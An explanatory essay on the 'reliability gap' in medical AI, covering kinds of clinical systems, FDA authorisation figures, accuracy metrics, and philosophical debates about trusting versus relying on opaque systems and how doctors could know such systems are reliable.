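# The reliability gap in medical AI: how it arises and how it might be bridged without overburdening doctors

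## What clinical AI systems do and who is expected to check them

A clinical AI system is software that takes in data about a patient and returns something a doctor or patient can act on, such as a mark on an X-ray, a probability or a drafted letter. Almost all current systems are built with machine learning. Instead of writing out medical rules, developers run a program on many past examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. The resulting system can be right very often and still be wrong about a particular patient, and the doctor who receives the output is usually expected to notice. How feasible this is depends a lot on what the system does and how soon anyone learns the right answer.

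### Four kinds of system

An image reader interprets a medical image and returns a finding. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), who study how AI affects trust between doctor and patient, use melanoma detection as an example. The software analyses the structure and border of a skin lesion in a magnified image and highlights areas by risk. If the doctor removes the lesion, a pathologist determines within days or weeks whether it is melanoma. If the software and the doctor both classify a melanoma as a harmless mole, no tissue goes to the laboratory, and the mistake is discovered only if the melanoma grows. Prompt confirmation also depends on follow-up testing when software marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are breast X-rays. Women called back for a biopsy get an answer soon, while others may have to wait until the next screening round, a year or more away.

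A risk predictor uses measurements to estimate the probability of an event, and a common hospital example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system calculates the risk from heart rate, temperature and blood results, and sends an alert when it passes a threshold. The outcome is known within hours or days, but treatment makes it hard to tell whether the alert was correct. If the team gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the antibiotics may have worked. Some newer products use richer inputs. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes TriVerity, a test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2025. It measures the activity of immune-response genes in a blood sample, and its software helps emergency staff tell bacterial infection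 from viral infection or from no infection.

Dementia prediction has a much longer time scale. Buhr and colleagues imagine a system that estimates from a brain scan whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease, then extend it to forecast how the disease will progress. The doctor can judge at once whether the forecast is plausible, but will probably not learn whether it was accurate until years later. Products are moving this way. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) for one week in October included brain MRI software that may help predict progression from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's.

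Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, take in text or speech and produce text. In clinics they draft visit notes, discharge instructions and replies to patients, and they answer doctors' questions about research and treatment. A doctor can check a visit note from memory if she reads the draft while she still remembers the visit. In the TechTarget trade article *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Ashish Atreja, a health-AI executive and former hospital information chief, said that such notes often need correcting and that uncorrected errors may stay in the record. An answer to a clinical question is harder to check because the doctor has to consult guidelines and studies, which can take much of the time the tool was meant to save.

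The therapy chatbot usually runs on a language model too, but the patient uses it alone. In the version Buhr and colleagues discuss, the chatbot provides psychotherapy after a doctor has made a diagnosis. They class this as replacing human interaction, whereas the melanoma and dementia systems only assist a doctor. Anyone who reads the transcript can judge whether a reply was plausible, but it takes time to see whether the therapy works, and nobody can trace the result to one reply.

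### How widely doctors use them

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled products it has authorised for sale in the United States, titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on it in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, about 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. Because the list only records authorisations, it does not show how many hospitals use a given product.

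Language models are almost absent from the FDA's list of authorised AI devices. Mesko found no authorised device that uses one, and MedTech Dive likewise reported that no device on the market uses generative AI (the wider class of systems that produce text, images or audio) "in a regulated way". An earlier MedTech Dive brief said only that most authorised AI devices do not use it. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports no authorisation under a psychiatry panel up to the end of 2025. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) is a briefing paper for an advisory committee meeting that November. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general and asked for comments.

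Doctors report quite different uses of AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% named at least one way they use AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

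The survey covered AI in general, so it gives no exact figure for language models, but the most common uses are the kind of work that language models do. The answers are self-reported, and because participation was voluntary, doctors who like AI may have been more likely to respond. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the tools that doctors report using most are probably ones that no device regulator has examined. Patients' own use is less clear. In the same survey, 30% of doctors guessed that most of their patients use AI, while 8% said that most of their patients tell them about it.

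### What "accurate" means

Suppose a hospital runs an image reader on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. These numbers are invented but not unusual.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| System does not flag the patient | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Makers usually quote these two figures, but a doctor looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are sick. Here it is 45 of 140, or 32%, so about two of every three flags are false alarms, even though the maker could fairly advertise the system as 90% accurate.

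The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is in the population. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is misleading here. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 950 of the original 1,000 patients correctly, compared with 900 for the image reader.

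Risk predictors also need to be well calibrated, because their output is a percentage. A predictor is well calibrated if its percentages match how often the event happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a computed risk of 20% have the event. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients. If a fault doubled every risk, so that 5% became 10% and 20% became 40%, the patients at highest risk would still rank highest, but a doctor who treats everyone above 30% would treat many people needlessly.

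All of these measures require a limited set of possible outputs and a known right answer, and note drafting has neither. A drafted note can omit an allergy, include a made-up symptom and get everything else right, and somebody has to decide how much each error counts. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a legal summary of the FDA's August paper, adds that these systems can give different outputs for similar inputs and that their errors can look entirely credible. A single sensitivity figure for a language model would therefore mean little without a narrow task and a scoring rule.

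### Opacity and the two ways of checking

An AI system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it reaches its output. Deep neural networks are the standard example. They turn pixels or words into a result through layers of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An engineer can print out all of these numbers without finding anything a doctor would recognise as a reason, such as a lesion's irregular border.

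Clinical AI systems vary in how opaque they are. Buhr and colleagues treat their melanoma system as transparent because the doctor knows which features it uses, the dementia forecaster as partly opaque because it derives its own criteria from the data, and the chatbot as something nobody can fully explain. Their melanoma system is probably easier to understand than many other image readers, which use deep learning. Secrecy is a separate problem that can add to this opacity. Mondaq notes that many generative AI devices run on another company's model, with little information about its training data. A contract or law could require disclosure of that information, but the network would still be just as hard to understand.

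A user who cannot follow how a system works can still check it in two ways. Case-level checking means judging whether one output is right for one patient, as when a radiologist looks at the marked area and decides whether she sees a tumour there. The checker needs some independent access to the answer, such as looking at the image, another test or memory of the visit. System-level testing means using many cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the system is right. The tester doesn't need to understand how the system works or have an opinion about any particular patient, but does need to find out what happened to a large number of patients.

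Succeeding at one of these does not accomplish the other. A radiologist who knows that a reader has 90% sensitivity still can't tell from that whether the woman in front of her is one of the five it missed. And a doctor usually sees too few cases to learn from them how good the system is. Buhr and colleagues suggest that doctors can assess the melanoma system's robustness by using it on new patients, which seems optimistic. If a dermatologist sees ten melanomas in a year, a system that catches 90% of melanomas has about a 35% chance of catching all ten, and one that catches only 80% has about an 11% chance. A year without a miss is therefore weak evidence for the better system, even if the dermatologist learns of every miss. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 385 patients with the disease, which at the rate in the table means following up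 about 7,700 patients.

### From maker to patient

The company that develops and sells typical mammography-reading software to American clinics knows the most about it. The company has the training images, the test results, the individual cases that the software got wrong, and the reasons for setting the threshold where it is. But it knows little about what happens after the sale unless hospitals send back images and outcomes.

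The FDA reviews what the maker submits. Of the 1,614 devices in Mesko's count, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Mesko describes this route as the easiest and says it needs no new clinical trials. Premarket approval, the strictest route, accounts for 21 devices. The public then gets a summary, and the FDA says these summaries leave out most of what an application may contain.

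Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested in a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. The other devices may still be accurate, and many have surely been tested on stored images, but an outsider will usually find no published evidence on whether a product helps patients.

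The hospital that uses the reader is its operator. It has the public summary and whatever the maker's sales staff hand over. Unlike the maker, it also has its patients' later diagnoses, which it could compare with the software's outputs if it had the staff. Scott Lucas of ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, said in December that hospitals report having no consistent way to know whether their AI tools perform as intended. ECRI had just won an FDA contract to build a monitoring system, so it has an interest in the problem, but Atreja told TechTarget much the same about most healthcare organisations.

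The radiologist then sees the X-ray, the mark on it and perhaps a score. She may learn the biopsy results of women she called back, but she will seldom hear about the rest. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for such outputs, often with limited insight into how they were produced. The agency doubts that people filter consistently, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

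Some researchers expect still more of doctors. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found calls for doctors to evaluate outputs, detect errors and explain AI predictions to patients. The articles disagree on whether doctors are equipped for any of this. In the AMA survey, 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot. Doctors seem to want help establishing that a tool works, since 88% said that validation by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important to their adopting one.

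Patients have the least information about these systems. A patient may not know that software helped read her mammogram. If she does know, she has no test results to consult and no second case to compare with her own, so she asks her doctor whether the system is any good. The doctor usually can't verify that either, a situation Buhr and colleagues call a reliability gap.

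## What the reliability gap is, and what it is not

A reliability gap is the difference between how a clinical AI system performs and what its users, doctors and patients, can verify about that performance. The gap is a lack of knowledge, so even an excellent system can have one. For example, software that catches 95% of melanomas has a reliability gap if nobody in the clinic can verify that rate. Poor performance is a separate problem. If the software catches only 60% and everybody knows it, there is no reliability gap, but the software is too inaccurate to be worth buying.

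The term comes from Buhr and colleagues' *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (2025), an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The four authors work in medical ethics and philosophy, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trusting someone means relying on them and also holding some further attitude, such as a belief in their goodwill or commitment. Such attitudes do not fit machines.
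2. Doctors and patients can therefore rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it.
3. Relying on a system is reasonable only if somebody can dependably assess how reliable it is.
4. When a system is opaque and works with little human direction, neither the doctor nor the patient can make that assessment.
5. The patient therefore relies on the system because she trusts her doctor, and the doctor stands proxy for something she cannot vouch for.

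The claims about assessment are the easiest to dispute, but the argument starts with trust.

### Trust and reliance

People rely on many things without trusting them. They rely on a chair not to collapse, but it would be odd to feel betrayed if it did. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Kant's neighbours, in her example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier also noticed that reliance can outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may go on buying there because they count on the guards to frighten off poisoners.

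Katherine Hawley thought that commitment, rather than motive, distinguishes trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. You can rely on his leftovers, but he never promised you any, so this isn't a matter of trust. If you have both agreed to eat together and he turns up with nothing, you can fairly expect an apology.

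This account fits medicine well because commitments can come from a role. The University of St Andrews' profile *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who has made no commitment to supply opioids, so a patient has no reason to distrust her for suggesting another treatment. She is committed to acting in the interests of his health, and would be untrustworthy if she failed to do so. Philosophers still disagree about the details. Kelsall, for instance, accepts the role of commitment but argues that trust doesn't require actual reliance, only the belief that the other person would meet the commitment if relied on.

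Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) applies these accounts to medicine. He compares a burglar, who relies on a homeowner leaving at nine every Monday, with a patient in chronic pain who goes to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years. Both rely on another person, but only the patient trusts that person. Hatherley argues that nobody can trust software as the patient trusts his GP. Software has no goodwill or motives, and if it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital.

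Some of the writers whom Buhr and colleagues discuss disagree and would give machines a more limited kind of trust, such as Taddeo's "e-trust", which is based on how often a system has succeeded at similar tasks. Alvarado, whose view *Beyond the algorithm* summarises, would allow AI at most "epistemic trust", meaning trust in it as a provider of information, and leaves open whether it deserves even that. Neither proposal would remove the reliability gap. E-trust requires a success rate that the doctor and patient don't have. The gap therefore seems to remain even if the opening premise about machines is wrong.

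The premise matters more to the question of whom the patient can trust instead. Karen Jones, quoted in the encyclopedia, holds that people can trust only things with wills, but she includes firms and government bodies. On that view, a patient could trust a hospital to test its software, or a regulator to keep bad products off the market. Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside. Buhr and colleagues mention institutional oversight and legislation, but in their account the doctor still has to bridge the gap.

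### Three tests and three cases

If doctors and patients can only rely on AI, they need a way to tell when that is reasonable. Buhr and colleagues take their tests for this from computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of a reliable process can justify a belief based on a computer's output, even if the person who holds it doesn't understand how the computer works.

- Verification and validation: did the developers implement the model correctly, and do its results match real-world data? For melanoma software, this includes comparing its findings with pathology reports.
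- Robustness: does the system hold up on data other than the data it learned from? A model that has overfitted has learned the quirks of its training images and does badly on new ones.
- Implementation history: has the system given reliable results in past use, and has someone kept it up to date?

Earlier versions of computational reliabilism also included expert knowledge. Buhr and colleagues drop it because it concerns the people around the software rather than the software itself. Juan Durán, who developed the view, counts expert competencies and research cultures among the indicators that an algorithm is reliable. Leaving them out is a drawback because it ignores the people who might assess a system on the doctor's behalf.

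Buhr and colleagues then apply the tests to the melanoma detector, the dementia forecaster and the therapy chatbot, asking what a doctor could assess.

| System | Verification and validation | Robustness | Implementation history | Effect on trust in the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | May strengthen it |
| Dementia forecaster | Partly, and only in retrospect | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the forecasts turn out |
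| Therapy chatbot | No | No | Only whether replies are plausible | Rises or falls with the chatbot's apparent performance |

The melanoma detector meets every criterion because the doctor can confirm its findings and look up its past performance. She can also explain it to the patient, so using it may make her look competent and caring.

The part of the dementia system that checks a scan for existing disease is much the same. Buhr and colleagues locate the first reliability gap in the forecasts, whose outcomes take a long time to appear. They ask whether a doctor who is responsible for such serious decisions should have to make a "leap of faith".

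The chatbot does worst, partly because success with one patient is little evidence of success with the next. If it disappoints, the patient will probably blame the doctor who recommended it. If it does very well, the patient may come to prefer it to the doctor. Buhr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ayers and others in which people sometimes preferred a chatbot's answers to those of doctors.

### Do the verdicts hold?

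The verdict on the melanoma detector looks too generous, because the detector probably has a reliability gap too. Robustness has to be tested at the system level, and one dermatologist sees too few melanomas to do that. Her clinic also has one set of lamps, one camera and one local population, so ordinary use won't show her what happens when any of these changes. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*, deliberately altered images and found that modest changes in brightness reduced a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. She can review an implementation history only if somebody has recorded one and is willing to share it. The gap is smaller for the melanoma detector because biopsies soon show whether it was right about the lesions she removes.

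The dementia verdict has a different problem. Buhr and colleagues hold that the doctor can assess how well the system works on new data, but also that nobody can confirm a forecast until years later. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because checking forecasts for new patients requires knowing what happened to those patients. A maker could avoid the wait by running the software on brain scans from 2016 and comparing its forecasts with the diagnoses those patients have received since. That would be a reasonable test, but it requires an archive and a research team, so a doctor cannot do it while treating people.

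Buhr and colleagues define implementation history as a record of consistently reliable results, but they also count the plausibility of the chatbot's replies towards it. A plausible reply need not be accurate, and Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes a high frequency of accurate outputs as the sign of a reliable algorithm.

Suppose a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder writes to a chatbot that he has checked the stove six times tonight and still can't sleep. A reply suggesting one last check to set his mind at rest would sound kind and fit his situation, but it would be bad therapy, because giving in to the urge to check tends to keep the disorder going. A psychiatrist reading the transcript might catch this, but the patient probably wouldn't. A thousand plausible replies would be weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable, because they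 would mainly show that it can write plausibly.

But Buhr and colleagues seem too pessimistic about how much anyone could learn about a chatbot's reliability. They argue that psychotherapy is so individual that success with one patient cannot reliably predict success with others. The same is true of human therapists and antidepressants, and researchers test both by comparing symptoms across large groups of patients. Reliability here means how often a chatbot helps people with a given condition, and such a study can estimate that, even though it can't predict whether the chatbot will help the man with the stove.

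So the three systems differ less than they appear to in the table. In each case, someone with enough patients whose outcomes are known could measure how well the system works, but an individual doctor mostly can't.

### Scanners and blood tests

Doctors already depend on many machines that they cannot check. Few could explain in detail how an MRI scanner turns radio signals into a picture, and a GP who receives a potassium result does not usually send the blood to a second laboratory. If a reliability gap exists whenever doctor and patient cannot verify a device themselves, then nearly every blood test involves one, and it is hard to see why AI needs a special term.

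In Buhr and colleagues' definition, opacity prevents doctors and patients from "independently" verifying reliability. If "independently" means by their own observation, the blood test is as opaque as the dementia forecaster. If it allows a doctor to consult results that someone competent has produced, the blood test is easier to verify. Laboratories routinely run control samples whose potassium content they already know, and outside schemes send the same specimens to many laboratories and compare the answers. The GP never sees these checks, but she can find out whether her laboratory takes part in such a scheme. For most clinical AI, she has no similar checks to ask about.

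The second reading is more useful, and it exposes a weak point in the argument. Buhr and colleagues claim that reliability must be open to assessment, and infer that the doctor or patient must be able to assess it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that when people act on a computer's results, assessing reliability responsibly typically requires "an institutionalized division of epistemic labor", in which some people do the testing so that others can rely on it. If they are right, a doctor doesn't need to assess the forecaster herself, as long as she has good reason to believe that somebody has and access to what they found.

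Clinical AI still differs from a blood test in how much of the doctor's thinking it takes over. Hatherley expects little change in trust if AI remains a tool like a stethoscope or a blood pressure monitor, because the doctor interprets the reading. When a potassium result does not fit the patient, the GP gets suspicious and repeats the test. A dementia forecast already includes much of the interpretation, and the GP may have little to compare it with. It is also much easier to prepare a sample with a known potassium content than to find out whether a patient will develop dementia. These differences make outside testing harder and more important, but not impossible.

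### The doctor as proxy

A patient who cannot assess an AI system relies instead on whether her doctor seems competent and concerned for her. Buhr and colleagues expect this trust in doctors to matter more as systems become more opaque and autonomous. Hatherley argues that if AI comes to outperform doctors, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and their relationship with patients will lose some of the trust that made it valuable. The two predictions are compatible, because a patient may trust her doctor completely while the doctor does little more than pass on what the software produced.

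Some evidence suggests that software gains its reputation through the people who use it. In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on tools for diagnosing rare diseases, clinical users and developers expected such tools to earn a reputation for reliability over time, as trusted people used them. The interviewees were professionals, so the study is only indirect evidence about patients.

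Doctors who use AI may also lose some of their patients' trust. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, showed people 12 written descriptions of medical encounters and asked about trust after each one. According to Buhr and colleagues, participants trusted a human doctor more than either a doctor working with AI or AI alone. The participants were reacting to imagined visits, and a patient who has known her doctor for years might respond differently.

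Hawley's account helps show what is wrong with the proxy role. A doctor can commit herself to acting in the patient's interest, to mentioning that she uses software and to finding out what others know about it. She cannot responsibly commit herself to the forecast being accurate, because she cannot make it accurate and often cannot tell whether it is. The practical lesson, according to the St Andrews profile, is that people who want to be trusted should not take on more than they can manage. But the patient may hear "the program puts your risk at 30%" as the doctor's own assurance. If the forecast is wrong, he may lose trust in her even though she kept every commitment she could responsibly make.

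Some patients have no proxy. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025), on language models in psychiatry, reports that parts of the rural United States have more than 30,000 patients for each psychiatrist. Someone there who starts using a therapy chatbot on his own knows just as little about it and has no doctor whose judgement he could rely on.

### Trust beforehand, evidence afterwards

*Trust Over Time*, a later conference abstract by the same four authors (Onder, Rudra and colleagues, 2026), adds that a patient can reasonably trust a doctor before the doctor has done anything for her, because the doctor's role carries responsibilities and the doctor can show goodwill and empathy at a first meeting. An AI system may come with good validation studies, but how reliable it was for a particular patient usually becomes clear only afterwards. Doctors therefore become "temporal proxies", who vouch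 for the system's performance before anyone can assess it.

This explains why the dementia forecaster is a difficult case. The patient has to decide now whether to move house or sell the business, and has only the doctor's word to go on. But a doctor's own forecast of dementia can't be confirmed for years either. At the first meeting, the patient has evidence of the doctor's goodwill, and a licence and exams as evidence of competence. The closest equivalent to the licence and exams for software is validation studies. On accuracy alone, the patient therefore has much the same grounds for trusting either forecast beforehand.

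The doctor's advantage is mostly that she keeps seeing the patient. If the patient's memory holds up better than expected, she can notice at the next visit and change the advice. Onder and colleagues build their recommendations on this. They want doctors to oversee the whole course of care, fit AI outputs into their developing view of the patient, and remain responsible for interpreting and revising what the system recommends. This is sensible medicine, but it would add to doctors' work, and the 2025 article ended with the question of how to bridge reliability gaps without overburdening them. The recommendations also wouldn't show how often the system is right, because even a doctor who follows each patient carefully can judge it only from her own patients.

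### Three problems that resemble it

Kuhn and Buettner also use the term "reliability gap", but they mean the difference between a model's excellent results in the laboratory and its safety in the clinic, whereas Buhr and colleagues mean a gap in what users can find out about how well a system works. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use, often causes performance to fall in the clinic. The two gaps often occur together, since a fall that nobody measures makes users' beliefs about a system even less accurate. They need different remedies, because better software can reduce the fall in performance and still leave doctors with no way of knowing that it has.

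The other two problems are easier to recognise. A responsibility gap arises when an AI system contributes to harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Lack of explanation means users cannot find out why the system gave a particular output. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* distinguishes uncertainty about AI-generated knowledge from uncertainty about responsibility, and links both to trust.

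An invented example can show how all four differ. Suppose a hospital predicts bedsores with a risk score that developers built using machine learning. The score adds up points for age, mobility and three other items, so any nurse can follow the sum. In the developers' own study, it flagged 80% of the patients who went on to get a sore.

The hospital compares a year of scores with its records and finds that the figure on its own wards is 65%. It tells the nurses and accepts liability for the score's errors. Performance has fallen between laboratory and clinic, but the staff know by how much and understand the score, and it is clear who is liable for errors.

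Now suppose the hospital had found the full 80% but had never settled who would be liable. A patient with a low score gets a serious sore. The nurse followed the protocol, the developers had published the error rate, and the hospital had checked the score as carefully as anyone could ask. This case has a responsibility gap, even though everyone involved knew how reliable the score was.

If the hospital replaces the points with a deep neural network, tests it on site, again finds 80% and accepts liability, only the explanation is missing. A nurse can't find out why the network flagged the man in bed four, but she knows how often it catches patients like him.

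Finally, suppose the hospital keeps the simple score and accepts liability, and the score does flag 80% of these patients, but nobody ever compares it with the records. The nurses understand every point in the score but do not know how many sores it misses. This is a reliability gap on its own, though it does not quite fit Buhr and colleagues' definition, which names opacity as the cause. Opacity is a common cause, but doctors and nurses know just as little if nobody has tested the system, or if nobody has told them the result.

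## Whether doctors must understand a system to know that it is reliable

A hospital can test a neural network on its own wards to learn how often it is right, but nobody can explain why it flagged a particular patient. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how often a system is right is enough to know that it is reliable. If it is, good testing closes the reliability gap, and doctors don't need to understand how the system works. If doctors also need to know the system's reasons, testing can only narrow the gap while the system remains opaque.

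### A record instead of an explanation

Computational reliabilism began as an answer to a problem about computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person if she cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. A programmer who knows her computer's circuits could justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but a large simulation has too many steps for anyone to check. If justification required checking them all, scientists would not be justified in believing most of what their computers produce.

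Durán and Formanek therefore look outside the computation for evidence that the process as a whole is reliable. Formally, they claim that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has so far been right by luck. This explains why a good record matters, but it doesn't set a minimum level of reliability. A sepsis alert that is right 60% of the time may well beat a lucky guesser, but whether that is good enough depends on how much harm false alarms and missed infections do.

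Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine using an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They count expert knowledge as evidence that such a program is reliable, in addition to the three tests that Buhr and colleagues use (verification and validation, robustness, and implementation history). For instance, an oncologist would probably object to a program that gave the same dose to patients with healthy kidneys and patients with failing kidneys.

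Buhr and colleagues omit this fourth indicator, but Durán and Jongsma are most interested in it, partly because reliability varies from place to place. They point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. So somebody has to judge whether a record from one hospital applies to another, and the record alone isn't enough to decide that.

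Durán and Jongsma argue that making software explain its diagnoses mostly shifts the problem to the explanations. Suppose a second program draws a heat map over a photograph of a mole, with red for the areas that supposedly mattered most to the diagnosis. The doctor has to take the heat map on faith too, since she can't check whether it matches what the first program did. This is a good argument against explanations from a second opaque program, but it does not apply to a system simple enough to read directly, like a bedsore score that adds up five items. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

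Durán and Jongsma compare AI with MRI scanners to answer a different objection, that doctors cannot be responsible for results they don't understand. They point out that doctors already operate scanners without being able to explain them fully, and still control them well enough to answer for mistakes. That seems right, but it doesn't show that doctors can judge an AI system as well as they can judge a scanner. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* lists scanners among the technologies that extend a doctor's sight. The radiologist reads the scanner's picture herself and will often notice if it is badly wrong. An image classifier, like the dementia forecaster, does the interpreting for her, and she can't tell from the output alone whether "benign" is correct.

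Doctors can have good reason to believe a system's forecast and still disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine software that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a preterm baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to put safety first. Others would wait for symptoms for the same reason, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

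### True by luck

In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) doubt that doctors can know an opaque system's prediction to be true. In their example, such a system predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer, and the doctor, who has evidence that the system is reliable, accepts its output. They argue that even if the output is correct, the doctor doesn't know it, because he is lucky to have ended up with a true belief, and knowledge is incompatible with luck.

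The textbook example of this kind of luck is a stopped clock. If its hands are stuck at ten past four, someone who happens to look at it at ten past four gets the time right without knowing the time. The luck is less obvious with the cancer software, because the software was working. To explain it, Schmidt and colleagues point out that the system is opaque, such systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check the output, and a great deal depends on it. If the software had malfunctioned that morning, the doctor could have seen an equally believable number and accepted it just as readily.

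Philosophers often express this as a safety condition: you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. Schmidt and colleagues use their own version, Safety*, which they apply from the doctor's perspective. Given what he has to go on, his belief could easily be false, even though he has evidence that the system is reliable. If knowledge requires Safety*, his belief does not count as knowledge.

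Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily let a doctor know that a system is right about a particular patient. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million has overwhelming reason to expect it to lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. Similarly, a system may be very likely to be right while the doctor has no way to tell whether this patient is one of the exceptions.

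But this argument may also imply that doctors don't know ordinary laboratory results. A GP can't check a potassium result from her desk either, laboratory machines do malfunction, and a wrong result can be dangerous. If she nevertheless knows her patient's potassium level, something must distinguish her from the doctor using the cancer software, and the best candidate is probably the laboratory's control samples, which would expose many malfunctions before a result reached her. A hospital could do something similar by regularly running its cancer software on old cases whose outcomes it knows. If the doctor knew about these tests, he would have a reason to think that he couldn't easily be wrong about whether the software was malfunctioning, even though he understood it no better than before. He would still have no way of spotting the mistakes that the software makes when it is working normally.

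It also matters whether the doctor needs a belief about one case or about the system. Perhaps he cannot know that this woman's cancer will not come back, but a good study could let him know that the software was right for 95 of every 100 patients like her. Doctors base most of their decisions on beliefs of the second kind, since hardly any treatment works for everyone. Durán and Jongsma may therefore disagree with Schmidt and colleagues less than it appears, because the first two mainly defend reasonable belief in a reliable system's results, while Schmidt and colleagues deny that a doctor can know an individual result is correct. But "like her" still needs a more precise definition.

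### Reasons a doctor can use

Other writers think that doctors need reasons even when a system's accuracy figures are excellent. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, starts from what patients want when they consult a doctor. During the Covid vaccination campaign, many people had heard about rare and sometimes fatal side effects. A doctor could give them the probabilities, but some also wanted to know what those probabilities meant for them. Medical statistics describe groups, and an individual patient may be an outlier. The doctor narrows this gap by interpreting the figures in light of what else she knows about medicine and the patient. According to Funer, her authority depends on this ability and on the patient being able to ask why she recommends one option over another.

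If two doctors disagree about a treatment, each can ask for the other's reasons, and they may discover that one of them has overlooked a drug interaction. This kind of exchange isn't possible with an opaque system. Funer describes a stalemate in which the doctor can keep her view or give it up, but has no way to weigh her reasons against the system's accuracy figure. If she gives up her view, she is recommending something that she cannot interpret and, he thinks, cannot take responsibility for. He would still allow opaque systems for decisions that are medical in a narrow sense, provided quality standards are in place, but asks for more insight into the system the more a decision involves a patient's life and values.

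Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe what a doctor could do with such insight. A doctor favours one treatment, but a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that this ethnicity is associated with genetic dispositions for a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. She might instead have found that the model had made a rare mistake about ethnicity, in which case she could have rejected its advice, even if the model was right 95% of the time.

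A doctor who disagrees with a black box cannot examine its reasons. If the model is more accurate than doctors, sticking to her own plan means knowingly choosing what is likely to be worse for the patient. Deferring to the model means acting against her own judgement without learning where she went wrong. Lim and colleagues see a loss of integrity in this. A patient might care more about getting the better treatment than about the doctor's integrity, and Lim and colleagues accept that greater accuracy may outweigh the benefits of transparency. In an emergency there may be no time to examine reasons anyway. They claim only that transparency has a distinct value, and experiments are needed to find out how much doctors benefit from explanations in practice.

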